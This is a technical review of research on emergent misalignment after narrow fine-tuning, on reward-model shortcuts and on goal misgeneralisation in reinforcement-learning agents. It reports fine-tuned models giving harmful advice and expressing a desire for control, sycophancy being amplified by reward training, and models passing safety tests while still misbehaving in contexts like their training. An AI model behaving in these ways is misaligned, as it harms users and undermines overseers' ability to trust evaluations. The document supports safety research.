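The steering experiments are good evidence that these features influence misaligned answers, but weaker evidence that one persona accounts for the whole effect. Models trained on different datasets misbehaved in different ways. For example, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave harmful advice. None of the models matched the behaviour that any single feature produced.

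### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation and argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which is stronger the more an input resembles the training data. To check this, they collected 822 test prompts that allow a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they passed these and the training prompts through the model and measured how far each test prompt's activations lay from the average for the training prompts. Another language model then scored how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were.

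Across 12 model and dataset combinations, the Spearman correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer averaged −0.73. (A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and −1 would mean that a greater distance always went with a less evil answer.) Before fine-tuning, the average was −0.07, so the later correlation wasn't simply due to prompts near the training data tending to get more evil answers anyway.

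The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to an individual prompt. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which smooths out much of the variation, and they reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest. In three of the four training datasets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, who also used activations from before fine-tuning, explained 20–50% of the variation between individual questions.

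If similarity matters, the format of the training data should matter too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues changed the format of the answers instead. When they asked their insecure-code models to answer in the format of a Python program, the rate of misaligned answers increased, even in models that had shown none on the plain questions.

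In one model, the direction of misalignment in activation space varied with the training data, contrary to an earlier study's claim that it is always the same. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

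Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to play an evil character. The prompted models showed no relation between distance and evilness, and the researchers conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to an evil persona.

That seems right if a persona is either on or off. But a fine-tuned model could strengthen a persona feature by different amounts depending on the prompt, and most on prompts that resemble the training data. A prompt's distance from the training data predicts where misalignment appears, but it doesn't explain why training on wrong advice about cars leads to suggestions for a bank robbery rather than, for example, wrong advice about cooking. To explain that, the pretrained model must already connect different kinds of bad behaviour.

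Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose an explanation based on overlapping features, which doesn't require a character. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Strengthening one feature therefore also strengthens its neighbours, in proportion to their similarity, and some of those neighbours may be harmful. This explanation could combine with either of the others. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models, data and training settings, so nobody can yet say which predicts best.

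### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers selected the eight questions behind the 20% figure after the experiment, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen beforehand, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, on subjects like deception, violence and the pursuit of power. They fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and separately on secure code to distinguish the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning itself, using two random seeds for each model. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both seeds. Three other models were significantly more misaligned with just one seed. GPT-4o also showed the effect, which tended to be stronger in larger models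 across all 13, with a correlation of 0.67.

Insecure code is a fairly weak trigger, though. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned on the same test. This is partly expected, because advice that endangers patients is close in subject to questions about harming people. The "2 of 12" result is therefore specific to the insecure code dataset and doesn't measure how many models are susceptible at all.

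Domingues and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a larger benchmark. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on 3,202 test items. For each training dataset, they left out test items from the same subject area. Models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave very differently, so a single percentage leaves out much of what a model learned.

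Superficial properties of the data can distort results too. Wang and colleagues reported that as few as 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. At first, the model also seemed to recover quickly, within 40 examples, and it then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

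The experiment tested one model and mainly one dataset, so its result doesn't refute the recovery from insecure code. But it does mean that a comparison of good and bad answers should match them for length, or the model may respond to the length rather than the advice.

### Stopping earlier

Early stopping can help if a model learns the narrow task before the broad behaviour appears. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not yet significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, this copy had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average, with at least 90% in five runs and 75% and 87% in the other two.

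Betley and colleagues had concluded from their experiments that early stopping was unlikely to help. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, misalignment became measurable after about 40 training steps and kept rising while the model was still improving at writing insecure code. The two papers used different models, batch sizes and tests, which could explain the difference in their findings.

The disagreement may also be partly about how to measure progress. In the made-up example, if training raises the score inside the domain by 6, the model misbehaves 88% of the time there and 27% of the time elsewhere. If training raises it by 8, the rates are 98% and 50%. The last part of training adds little misbehaviour inside the domain but nearly doubles it elsewhere, so stopping earlier is worthwhile, even though the misbehaviour began to spread at the first step. An unsafe trend can also be present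 before it becomes statistically significant.

Early stopping worked much less well for medical advice. Broad misalignment appeared after the models had learned only 39% of the task on average, and early stopping could not prevent it in any run while keeping 90% of the task. Early stopping did help with another side effect, a decline in truthfulness, and could prevent four of the six cases while keeping at least 90% of the task.

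Companies that offer fine-tuning online often don't let customers save copies of the model partway through training. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein therefore lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance, but they tried only one such setting.

Which layers are trained may matter more than how long training lasts. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only three neighbouring layers at a time. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers produced a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains they tested. The slope from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, for example, was 0.37 for the last layers and 0.63 for the first. But sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

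### Holding the other behaviour in place

A more direct remedy is to penalise changes the designers don't want. The usual form compares the model with a fixed reference model, typically the one from before fine-tuning:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every answer, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

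The penalty's effect depends on which prompts *x* it covers. In the made-up example, the intended change inside the domain, from 1.8% to 50%, has a divergence of about 1.3, while the unwanted change outside it, from 1.8% to 12%, has a divergence of only 0.13. A penalty on prompts from the training domain would therefore oppose the lesson about ten times as strongly as a penalty on other prompts would oppose its spread. On prompts from other domains, the penalty works like examples of correct behaviour, but the reference model supplies the answers, so the penalty preserves whatever that model does there, good or bad. If later training omits the penalty, the model may return to the broad solution, as Soligo and colleagues found.

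In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared a KL penalty with three alternatives. The first alternative penalises changes in the model's internal features. The second adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that training is less likely to change the weights to produce it. The third mixes in examples from a general dataset of instructions and good answers. They judged each method on whether it prevented broad misalignment, still allowed the model to learn the narrow behaviour and harmless new tasks, and kept the answers coherent.

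Mixing in general examples worked best overall, provided the researchers chose them well. They selected examples by comparing the probabilities that an aligned model and a misaligned model assigned to the text. The method therefore needs a misaligned model, as well as extra data and computation.

The share of good examples needed to prevent misalignment depends on the task. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice but only at 75% for code. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, when the models still passed the misalignment test, so a mixture may change a model without causing it to fail such a test.

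### Asking for the bad behaviour

The third control of Betley and colleagues, in which users requested the insecure code, suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, which leaves the bad answers in the data. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, such as an instruction to be malicious. The model can then fit the examples by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to change how it behaves without one. Developers remove the instruction after training.

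According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Tan and colleagues used this method in 2025 to reduce emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. Suitable prompts can still bring much of the bad behaviour back, so the training in effect ties it to a cue instead of removing it. Developers also have to know which behaviour to name. Domingues and colleagues mention later work in which models passed the standard tests after such interventions but still became misaligned when the context resembled their training.

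## How does learning from reward differ from learning from labels?

A label gives the correct output for an example, whereas a reward only scores what the system did. When OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning to make o3-mini misaligned, they gave it no bad answers to copy and only scored its own answers.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. For a game-playing agent, the state might be the current screen and the actions its possible moves. A language model is also a policy, and its actions are pieces of text. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions, such as one game or one complete answer, and the reward is a number that scores it. A value function estimates the average reward that will follow from a given state if the agent keeps following the policy.

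### The two gradients

Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives the answer *y* to the input *x*. Supervised training on the correct answer *y*\* moves the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

which makes that answer more likely. This is the gradient of the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) with its sign reversed. The policy gradient, which training from reward follows, is

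$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here the answers *y* come from the policy itself, *r* is the reward, and *b* is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward for that input. The difference *r* − *b* is the advantage. Training makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so the average of ∇log π is zero.

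*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes supervised training as a special case of the policy gradient, in which the answers come from a fixed dataset and the advantage is always 1. To see what changes when the policy has to produce the answers, suppose it takes a shortcut 90% of the time, makes another mistake 9% of the time and gives the right answer 1% of the time. The table shows how a single example pushes the score behind each probability:

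| Training signal | Shortcut | Other mistake | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label with the right answer | −0.90 | −0.09 | +0.99 |
| Attempt gives the right answer, advantage +1 | −0.90 | −0.09 | +0.99 |
| Attempt takes the shortcut, advantage −1 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.01 |

The policy learns as much from a successful attempt as from a label, but only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. A failed attempt lowers the shortcut's probability but doesn't show which alternative is right. Most of the lost probability goes to the other mistake, because that was the next most likely answer.

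Failures still help correct an overly general concept. A policy that answers "dog" to a photograph of a cat and loses reward for it produces the negative example that the dog detector's training set lacked. But this works only if cats appear during training, the policy makes the mistake there, and the reward penalises it. If the policy never tries a broad behaviour in some situation, training doesn't directly correct that behaviour there.

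### The policy shapes its own data

With labelled data, the probability that *n* random examples all miss a region of probability *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula applies in reinforcement learning, but *p* depends on the policy and changes during training.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for picking up dirt and learns to vacuum anything brown. This works well in the hall, but in the bedroom the robot would ruin a brown rug and lose reward. Early in training it chooses rooms almost at random and enters the bedroom in 10% of runs, so 1,000 runs would include about 100 visits. If it then earns so much reward in the hall that it enters the bedroom in only 0.1% of runs, 1,000 more runs have a 37% chance of including no visit at all. Because the shortcut works in the hall, the robot rarely enters the room where it would fail, and the engineers might not discover the problem until someone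 closes the hall door.

A labelled dataset doesn't change in this way. Once a classifier relies on backgrounds, the 56 waterbirds on land are still in the training set and still contribute to the loss.

The dependence can also help. A policy that overuses a behaviour generates many examples of it, so if the behaviour fails and lowers the reward, training has many chances to correct it. Shortcuts are harder to correct when they succeed in the situations the policy usually encounters.

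### One reward for everything

A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Its gradient is therefore a sum over all of them, and in the simplest method every term has the same advantage:

$$(r - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

When a language model is rewarded for solving a problem, training reinforces the decisive step along with the greeting, the wording and the length of the answer. The credit assignment problem is working out which actions led to the reward.

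Over many trajectories, credit and blame cancel out for an action unrelated to success, but not for one that is correlated with success without causing it. Suppose a model gives long answers half the time, and checks its work in 80% of long answers but only 20% of short ones. Checked answers are right 90% of the time and unchecked ones 50%. Long answers are then right 82% of the time and short ones 58%, so training pushes the model towards long answers, although only the checking helps. If the model eventually checks every answer, long and short ones do equally well and the reward stops favouring length. By then the model may write longer answers than before, and the reward doesn't favour a return to shorter ones.

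A value function can reduce the problem by giving each action its own advantage, based on how much it raises the expected reward at that point. A greeting doesn't change the expected reward, so it gets no credit. But even a perfect value function would still lead to credit for length in this example, because under the current policy a long answer is more likely to be right.

Engineers can also reward individual steps, but *RLVP* (2026) says that learned rewards of this kind are notoriously vulnerable once a policy trains against them.

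### When every attempt fails alike

Many language models learn from reward by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need a value function. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage depends on how it compares with the rest. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the formula as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

where *R̄* and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all the rewards are the same, every advantage is zero.

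Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time and follows a failing shortcut the other 99%, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If it writes answers in groups of eight, all eight fail with probability 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92, so about 92% of groups provide no learning signal, even though every answer in them is wrong. On average, the policy needs 13 groups, or about 100 answers, to get a group with a correct answer.

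In most groups that provide a signal, one answer succeeds and seven fail. The successful answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure gets −0.38. Averaged over all groups, the push towards the right answer is about 0.026, whereas a label would give a push of 0.99 every time.

More generally, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts is uniform with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) notes:

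| How often the policy takes the failing shortcut | Uniform groups, 8 attempts | Uniform groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a shortcut that always succeeds in training also produces groups with uniform rewards. These rewards provide no signal for changing the policy, just as labels provide none for changing a classifier whose shortcut fits them all.

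Larger groups help, but training on expected reward still gives little weight to inputs on which the policy rarely succeeds. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) compares the exact gradients for an input on which the policy succeeds with probability *p*. Training on expected reward follows ∇*p*, while training on labels follows ∇log *p* = ∇*p*/*p*, which is 100 times as large when *p* is 1%. GRPO lies in between, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards multiplies the weight of hard inputs by roughly 1/√*p*.

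Researchers tested the difference by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with labels and with reward. With reward, the network sampled a category and received 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. A network that guesses at random among 1,000 categories is right 0.1% of the time. Training on labels improved the network steadily, but training on reward made no meaningful progress, even with a very large number of samples per image.

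In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had already proved that the gradient of the expected reward for an input becomes very small when the policy's answers to it all earn nearly the same reward, whether that reward is high or low. To find out whether this slows learning even without sampling errors, they built classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels for each example. They then used either reward or supervised learning to train it towards a single label, which for some examples was not among the earlier ones. On those examples, training on reward couldn't reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly did.

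The usual remedy is to start with supervised fine-tuning. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Razin and colleagues found that reward training alone reached an average test reward of 0.12, compared with 0.54 when it followed a supervised phase. For some datasets, a supervised phase with labels for only 1% of the inputs was enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with a full one. These experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards. Larger pretrained models may succeed often enough to learn from many prompts on which these two would always fail.

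Other remedies change which prompts a policy trains on. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces prompts whose attempts all earn the same reward with new ones. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on a small subset of prompts and use its success rates before and after to predict which prompts will give mixed results. Choosing prompts this way improved the accuracy of models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Both methods make training more efficient, but they move it away from prompts on which every attempt fails. Those may include prompts where a shortcut always gives the wrong answer.

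Tajwar and colleagues instead average the gradient over only the successful attempts, which comes closer to label training as the number of attempts grows. With eight attempts per prompt, this raises the weight of a prompt with a 1% success rate from 1 to about 8, whereas a label would give it a weight of 100. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap by giving prompts with low success rates a larger share of the attempts. No method of this kind can learn directly from a prompt if every attempt fails.

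### Learning from the network's own estimates

GRPO compares attempts with each other, but many game-playing and robotic agents learn a value function. It often takes the form *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected total reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. Nobody can supply the correct values as labels, so the network usually builds its own targets by bootstrapping:

$$L(\theta) = \sum \big(r + \gamma\,\bar{Q}(s', a') - Q_\theta(s, a)\big)^2$$

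The target is the immediate reward *r* plus the value of the next state *s*′ and action *a*′, as estimated by a slightly older copy of the network, *Q̄*. The discount γ gives later rewards less weight. This looks like ordinary regression, except that each round of targets contains the errors and biases of the previous round.

In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) found that this changes the effect of implicit regularisation. They measured the effective rank of a network's last layer of features, roughly the number of independent directions the features use. On Atari games, networks with 512 features ended up using only 20 to 100 directions. Performance usually got worse as the rank fell, because the networks increasingly gave different situations similar features and could no longer fit the values they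 needed.

In supervised learning, a network's preference for representing inputs with few directions is often useful. With bootstrapping, the simplified network produces the targets for its next round of training, which simplifies it again, so the rank of its representation keeps falling. In experiments, the rank did not collapse when the targets were the total rewards that actually followed. It still collapsed when the network was restarted from random parameters in each round, so a bad starting point was not the cause.

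Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, to keep the rank of its learned features high. With a fixed dataset, the penalty improved performance on all 16 Atari games they tested, by a median of 74.5%. But when DQN collected its own data, the penalty lowered median performance by 11.5%. They acknowledge that the penalty treats a symptom and not the root cause.

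Their later work revises the explanation. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, found that bootstrapping alone was harmless if the next action *a*′ was always one recorded in the dataset. The problem appeared when the targets used other actions, even ones that the policy behind the data could easily have chosen. Under a simplified model of the noise in training, they derived the implicit regulariser

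$$R(\theta) = \sum_i \|\nabla_\theta Q(s_i, a_i)\|^2 - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta Q(s_i, a_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta Q(s_i', a_i')$$

where training treats the second gradient in the product as fixed. Training tends towards solutions with a low *R*. The first term also appears in supervised learning with noisy labels, where it favours networks whose outputs change little when the parameters change. The second is specific to bootstrapping, and its minus sign favours networks that process each state and the next one alike. If the next action is in the dataset, the first term also covers it and limits the effect.

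They call the result feature co-adaptation. It could be harmful where one step separates safety from disaster, because standing beside a cliff and stepping off it should have very different values. Even when training started from a good network, performance declined while the training loss stayed low.

DR3 adds an explicit penalty on the similarity between the features of consecutive states. The penalty helps because it counteracts a specific implicit regulariser. Across 17 Atari games, with 5% of the available data, it raised the average score during training from 78 to 106 for one algorithm and from 26 to 60 for another.

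These experiments used fixed datasets, which removes the effects of a policy choosing its own data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied agents that collect their own data. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks on them 100,000 times and then resumed normal training. After almost a million further steps, the robot still hadn't recovered.

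No practical system would train so long on so little data, but less extreme training caused similar trouble. A robot trained with nine network updates per step, instead of the usual one, performed badly. A new network with random parameters learned quickly when it started with the data this robot had collected, so the data was good enough, but the old network had lost the ability to learn from it.

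Nikishin and colleagues therefore periodically reset the last layers of an agent's networks (or, for one algorithm, the entire networks) and kept the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised one algorithm's typical score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762, though the first algorithm's confidence intervals overlap. Weight decay and dropout did not solve the problem.

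Resets help here even though restarting the network did not improve the rank. Nikishin and colleagues measured how well the agents performed, not the rank of their features, and early overfitting and rank loss are probably separate problems. Neither result carries over directly to language models trained with GRPO, which has no value network.

### When the reward is itself a classifier

For a maths problem or a game, a program can often compute the reward. For the quality of an essay, developers usually train a reward model on human judgements. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices:

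$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Training a reward model on preferences is logistic classification of pairs, so the model can learn shortcuts like any other classifier. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat several known problems as shortcuts, including rewarding length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy. *DynaCF* (2026) adds formatting and expressions of confidence.

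Whether a shortcut raises or lowers a reward model's scores depends on the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers on mathematical reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers planted a shortcut by adding the same sycophantic opening to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair has the opening, it is the preferred one 94% of the time. A reward model that used only the opening would fit those pairs best by adding about 2.8 points to the score of any answer that has it.

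A reward model's inputs come from the policy, and training steers the policy towards whatever scores highest. The simplest way to use a reward model is to sample *N* answers and keep the best. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats *N* as a measure of optimisation pressure. Suppose a model begins 10% of its answers with flattery, and the reward model's bonus for flattery outweighs every other difference between answers. With *N* = 16, at least one answer begins with flattery 81% of the time, so 81% of the selected answers will begin with flattery. Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes how often the model produces flattery.

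Training a policy against a reward model can also break the correlation that made the shortcut useful. If people write long answers mostly when they have a lot to explain, length is a fair sign of quality in the preference data. But a policy can add length without adding explanation, and the reward model will still score the longer answer higher.

More comparisons don't necessarily stop a model from relying on a spurious feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In the paper's simplified setting, this reliance can persist even with unlimited data from the same source. For example, preferred answers may be longer on average, or differences in length may correlate with differences in quality. A larger sample preserves both patterns because they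 are properties of the distribution it comes from.

Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of answers of equal quality that differ only in the spurious feature. Each answer in a pair is equally likely to get the label "preferred", so relying on the feature can only increase the loss. Let *m* be the difference in reward that the policy implicitly assigns to the two answers, and *d* the difference in their spurious features. The gradient of the loss on a tie is then

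$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

where β is a constant of the training method. Gradient descent moves the other way and so reduces the policy's preference. A tie has no effect if the policy is already indifferent, so Moya and colleagues select the ties with the largest *m*. In their experiments, which included large language models, this reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

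Ye and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss when the reward correlates with any feature on a list of suspected shortcuts. They report better accuracy on preference data from new sources. Their method needs that list, and building ties requires a way to change the spurious feature without changing the quality of the answer. Developers who don't suspect that their reward model favours confident wording are unlikely to list it or build ties for it.

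## Why do agents trained by reward pursue the wrong goal?

A reward model that favours confident wording gives a policy the wrong reward. But an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is correct in every training situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes this failure, called goal misgeneralisation. The trained agents stayed competent in a new environment but earned little reward there, because they behaved as if they wanted something else.

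### Skilled at the wrong thing

Goal misgeneralisation is easy to confuse with two other failures. Suppose a game rewards an agent for reaching a coin at the end of a level, and someone then moves the coin:

| Failure | What the agent does | Reward it earns |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | falls into a pit or gets stuck | low |
| Goal misgeneralisation | runs skilfully to the place where the coin used to be | low |
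| Badly specified reward | does the same, because the designers had programmed the reward for reaching that place | high |

An agent with a badly specified reward and an agent whose goal has misgeneralised may behave identically, but they need different fixes. Designers have to correct a badly specified reward. When the goal has misgeneralised, the reward is already right, and the agent needs training situations in which the intended goal and the learned one lead to different rewards. Langosco and colleagues consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a competent agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one only causes accidents.

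Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour. Let τ be a trajectory in the new environment. Either the agent is optimising some reward function *R*, or it is a "device" *d* that follows a fixed policy without optimising anything. Averaging over the possibilities gives

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

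where η is the prior probability of each reward function or device. A policy's goal has misgeneralised if it earns little of the intended reward and, on average, *p*_agent is larger than *p*_device.

The researchers compared the agent and device explanations in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal square. When a policy went reliably to the old position of the goal, the negative log-probability was 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation (lower means a better fit). When a policy had memorised one path and moved at random after the start changed, the values were 72 and 69, so the device explanation fitted better. The calculation is intractable in large environments, and it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals, so in practice researchers have to judge from behaviour.

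Langosco and colleagues identify two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it will probably memorise sequences of actions. There must also be a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. Both conditions are easy to meet, so whether an agent adopts the proxy depends mostly on its inductive bias. They expect agents to favour proxies that rely on simpler features or offer more frequent rewards.

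### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with program-generated levels, so an agent can practise on many different ones. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In the training levels of Langosco and colleagues, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved it to random accessible places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. "The end of the level" is a displaced concept of success because it includes ends without coins and excludes coins elsewhere.

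The researchers then trained agents on levels, some of which had a randomly placed coin. When only 2% of levels were like this, agents went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped more. Even agents trained without any such levels missed the coin less often than they would have if it were invisible, so they hadn't ignored it completely.

The behaviour of these agents fits both "run right" and "run to the wall" as descriptions of what they learned. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and in all of them it went through and kept moving right.

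The agents' policy had learned to move right, but the value function trained alongside it had learned to favour the wall. Its estimates were highest just before the wall. In a test on 950 images, they were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but did not depend noticeably on whether a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could misgeneralise in this way even if its value function had learned the intended goal.

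### Mazes, keys and chests

In another game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the mouse did in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, by which point going to the corner did not reliably lead to the cheese even in training.

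In a different maze, the agent could not rely on location, because the yellow diagonal line it was rewarded for reaching appeared at a random position. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). The image classifiers that Scimeca and colleagues tested also preferred colour to shape. As with the stars and moons, though, nothing in training marked shape as the right answer.

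In the third game, keys and chests, collecting keys is a proxy that is useful only up to a point. An agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys they held.

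The agent learned an overly general concept of a worthwhile key, one that covers every key instead of only those for which a chest remains. In training, the intended and learned concepts covered almost the same keys. Picking up keys also happened more often than opening chests, which may have made it easier to learn.

### Regularisation and new levels

Regularisation helps agents with levels they haven't played before. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels, few enough to cause substantial overfitting. Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation improved the agents' success on new levels. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) cites this work as evidence that methods from supervised learning carry over to reinforcement learning.

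Their best agent combined augmentation, weight decay and batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations within each batch. But the best combination seems to depend on the details of training. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) reports further CoinRun experiments that used augmentation and weight decay throughout, where adding batch normalisation gave the worst result of the methods compared.

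We can't tell from these gains which goal the agents learned, because the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. If the coin is always at the end, an agent that seeks coins and an equally skilled agent that runs to the right succeed in the same levels. This is true with or without weight decay, so a higher success rate isn't evidence for either goal.

Regularisation could make the consequences of learning the wrong goal worse. Suppose it raises the share of new levels that an agent can finish from 70% to 90%. If the agent has learned to run right, it will run past a misplaced coin in more levels. Robust skills are one of the two conditions for goal misgeneralisation, and regularisation helps to provide them. To give the intended goal an advantage, the training levels have to vary the position of the coin as well as the obstacles.

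### Searching the web for a maths answer

Language models that use tools can learn similar shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. They used GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at each prompt, and rewarded only correct final answers. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 maths problems, for which Python helps.

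In each run, the researchers added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, such as a label that looked as if it came from a web index. They then gave the trained model maths problems with and without the cue. The share of search calls, in per cent, was:

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
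| "Reference" tag | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |

The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of simpler problems. The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. The cue had little effect on models trained without it.

The reward was unlikely to correct this, because a model can search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. On GSM8K, the web index label raised searching by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. With the instruction about tags, accuracy fell further, from 93.4% to 81.6%. In these runs, the cue also never appeared with a maths problem during training, so the model could not learn that searching was unnecessary there.

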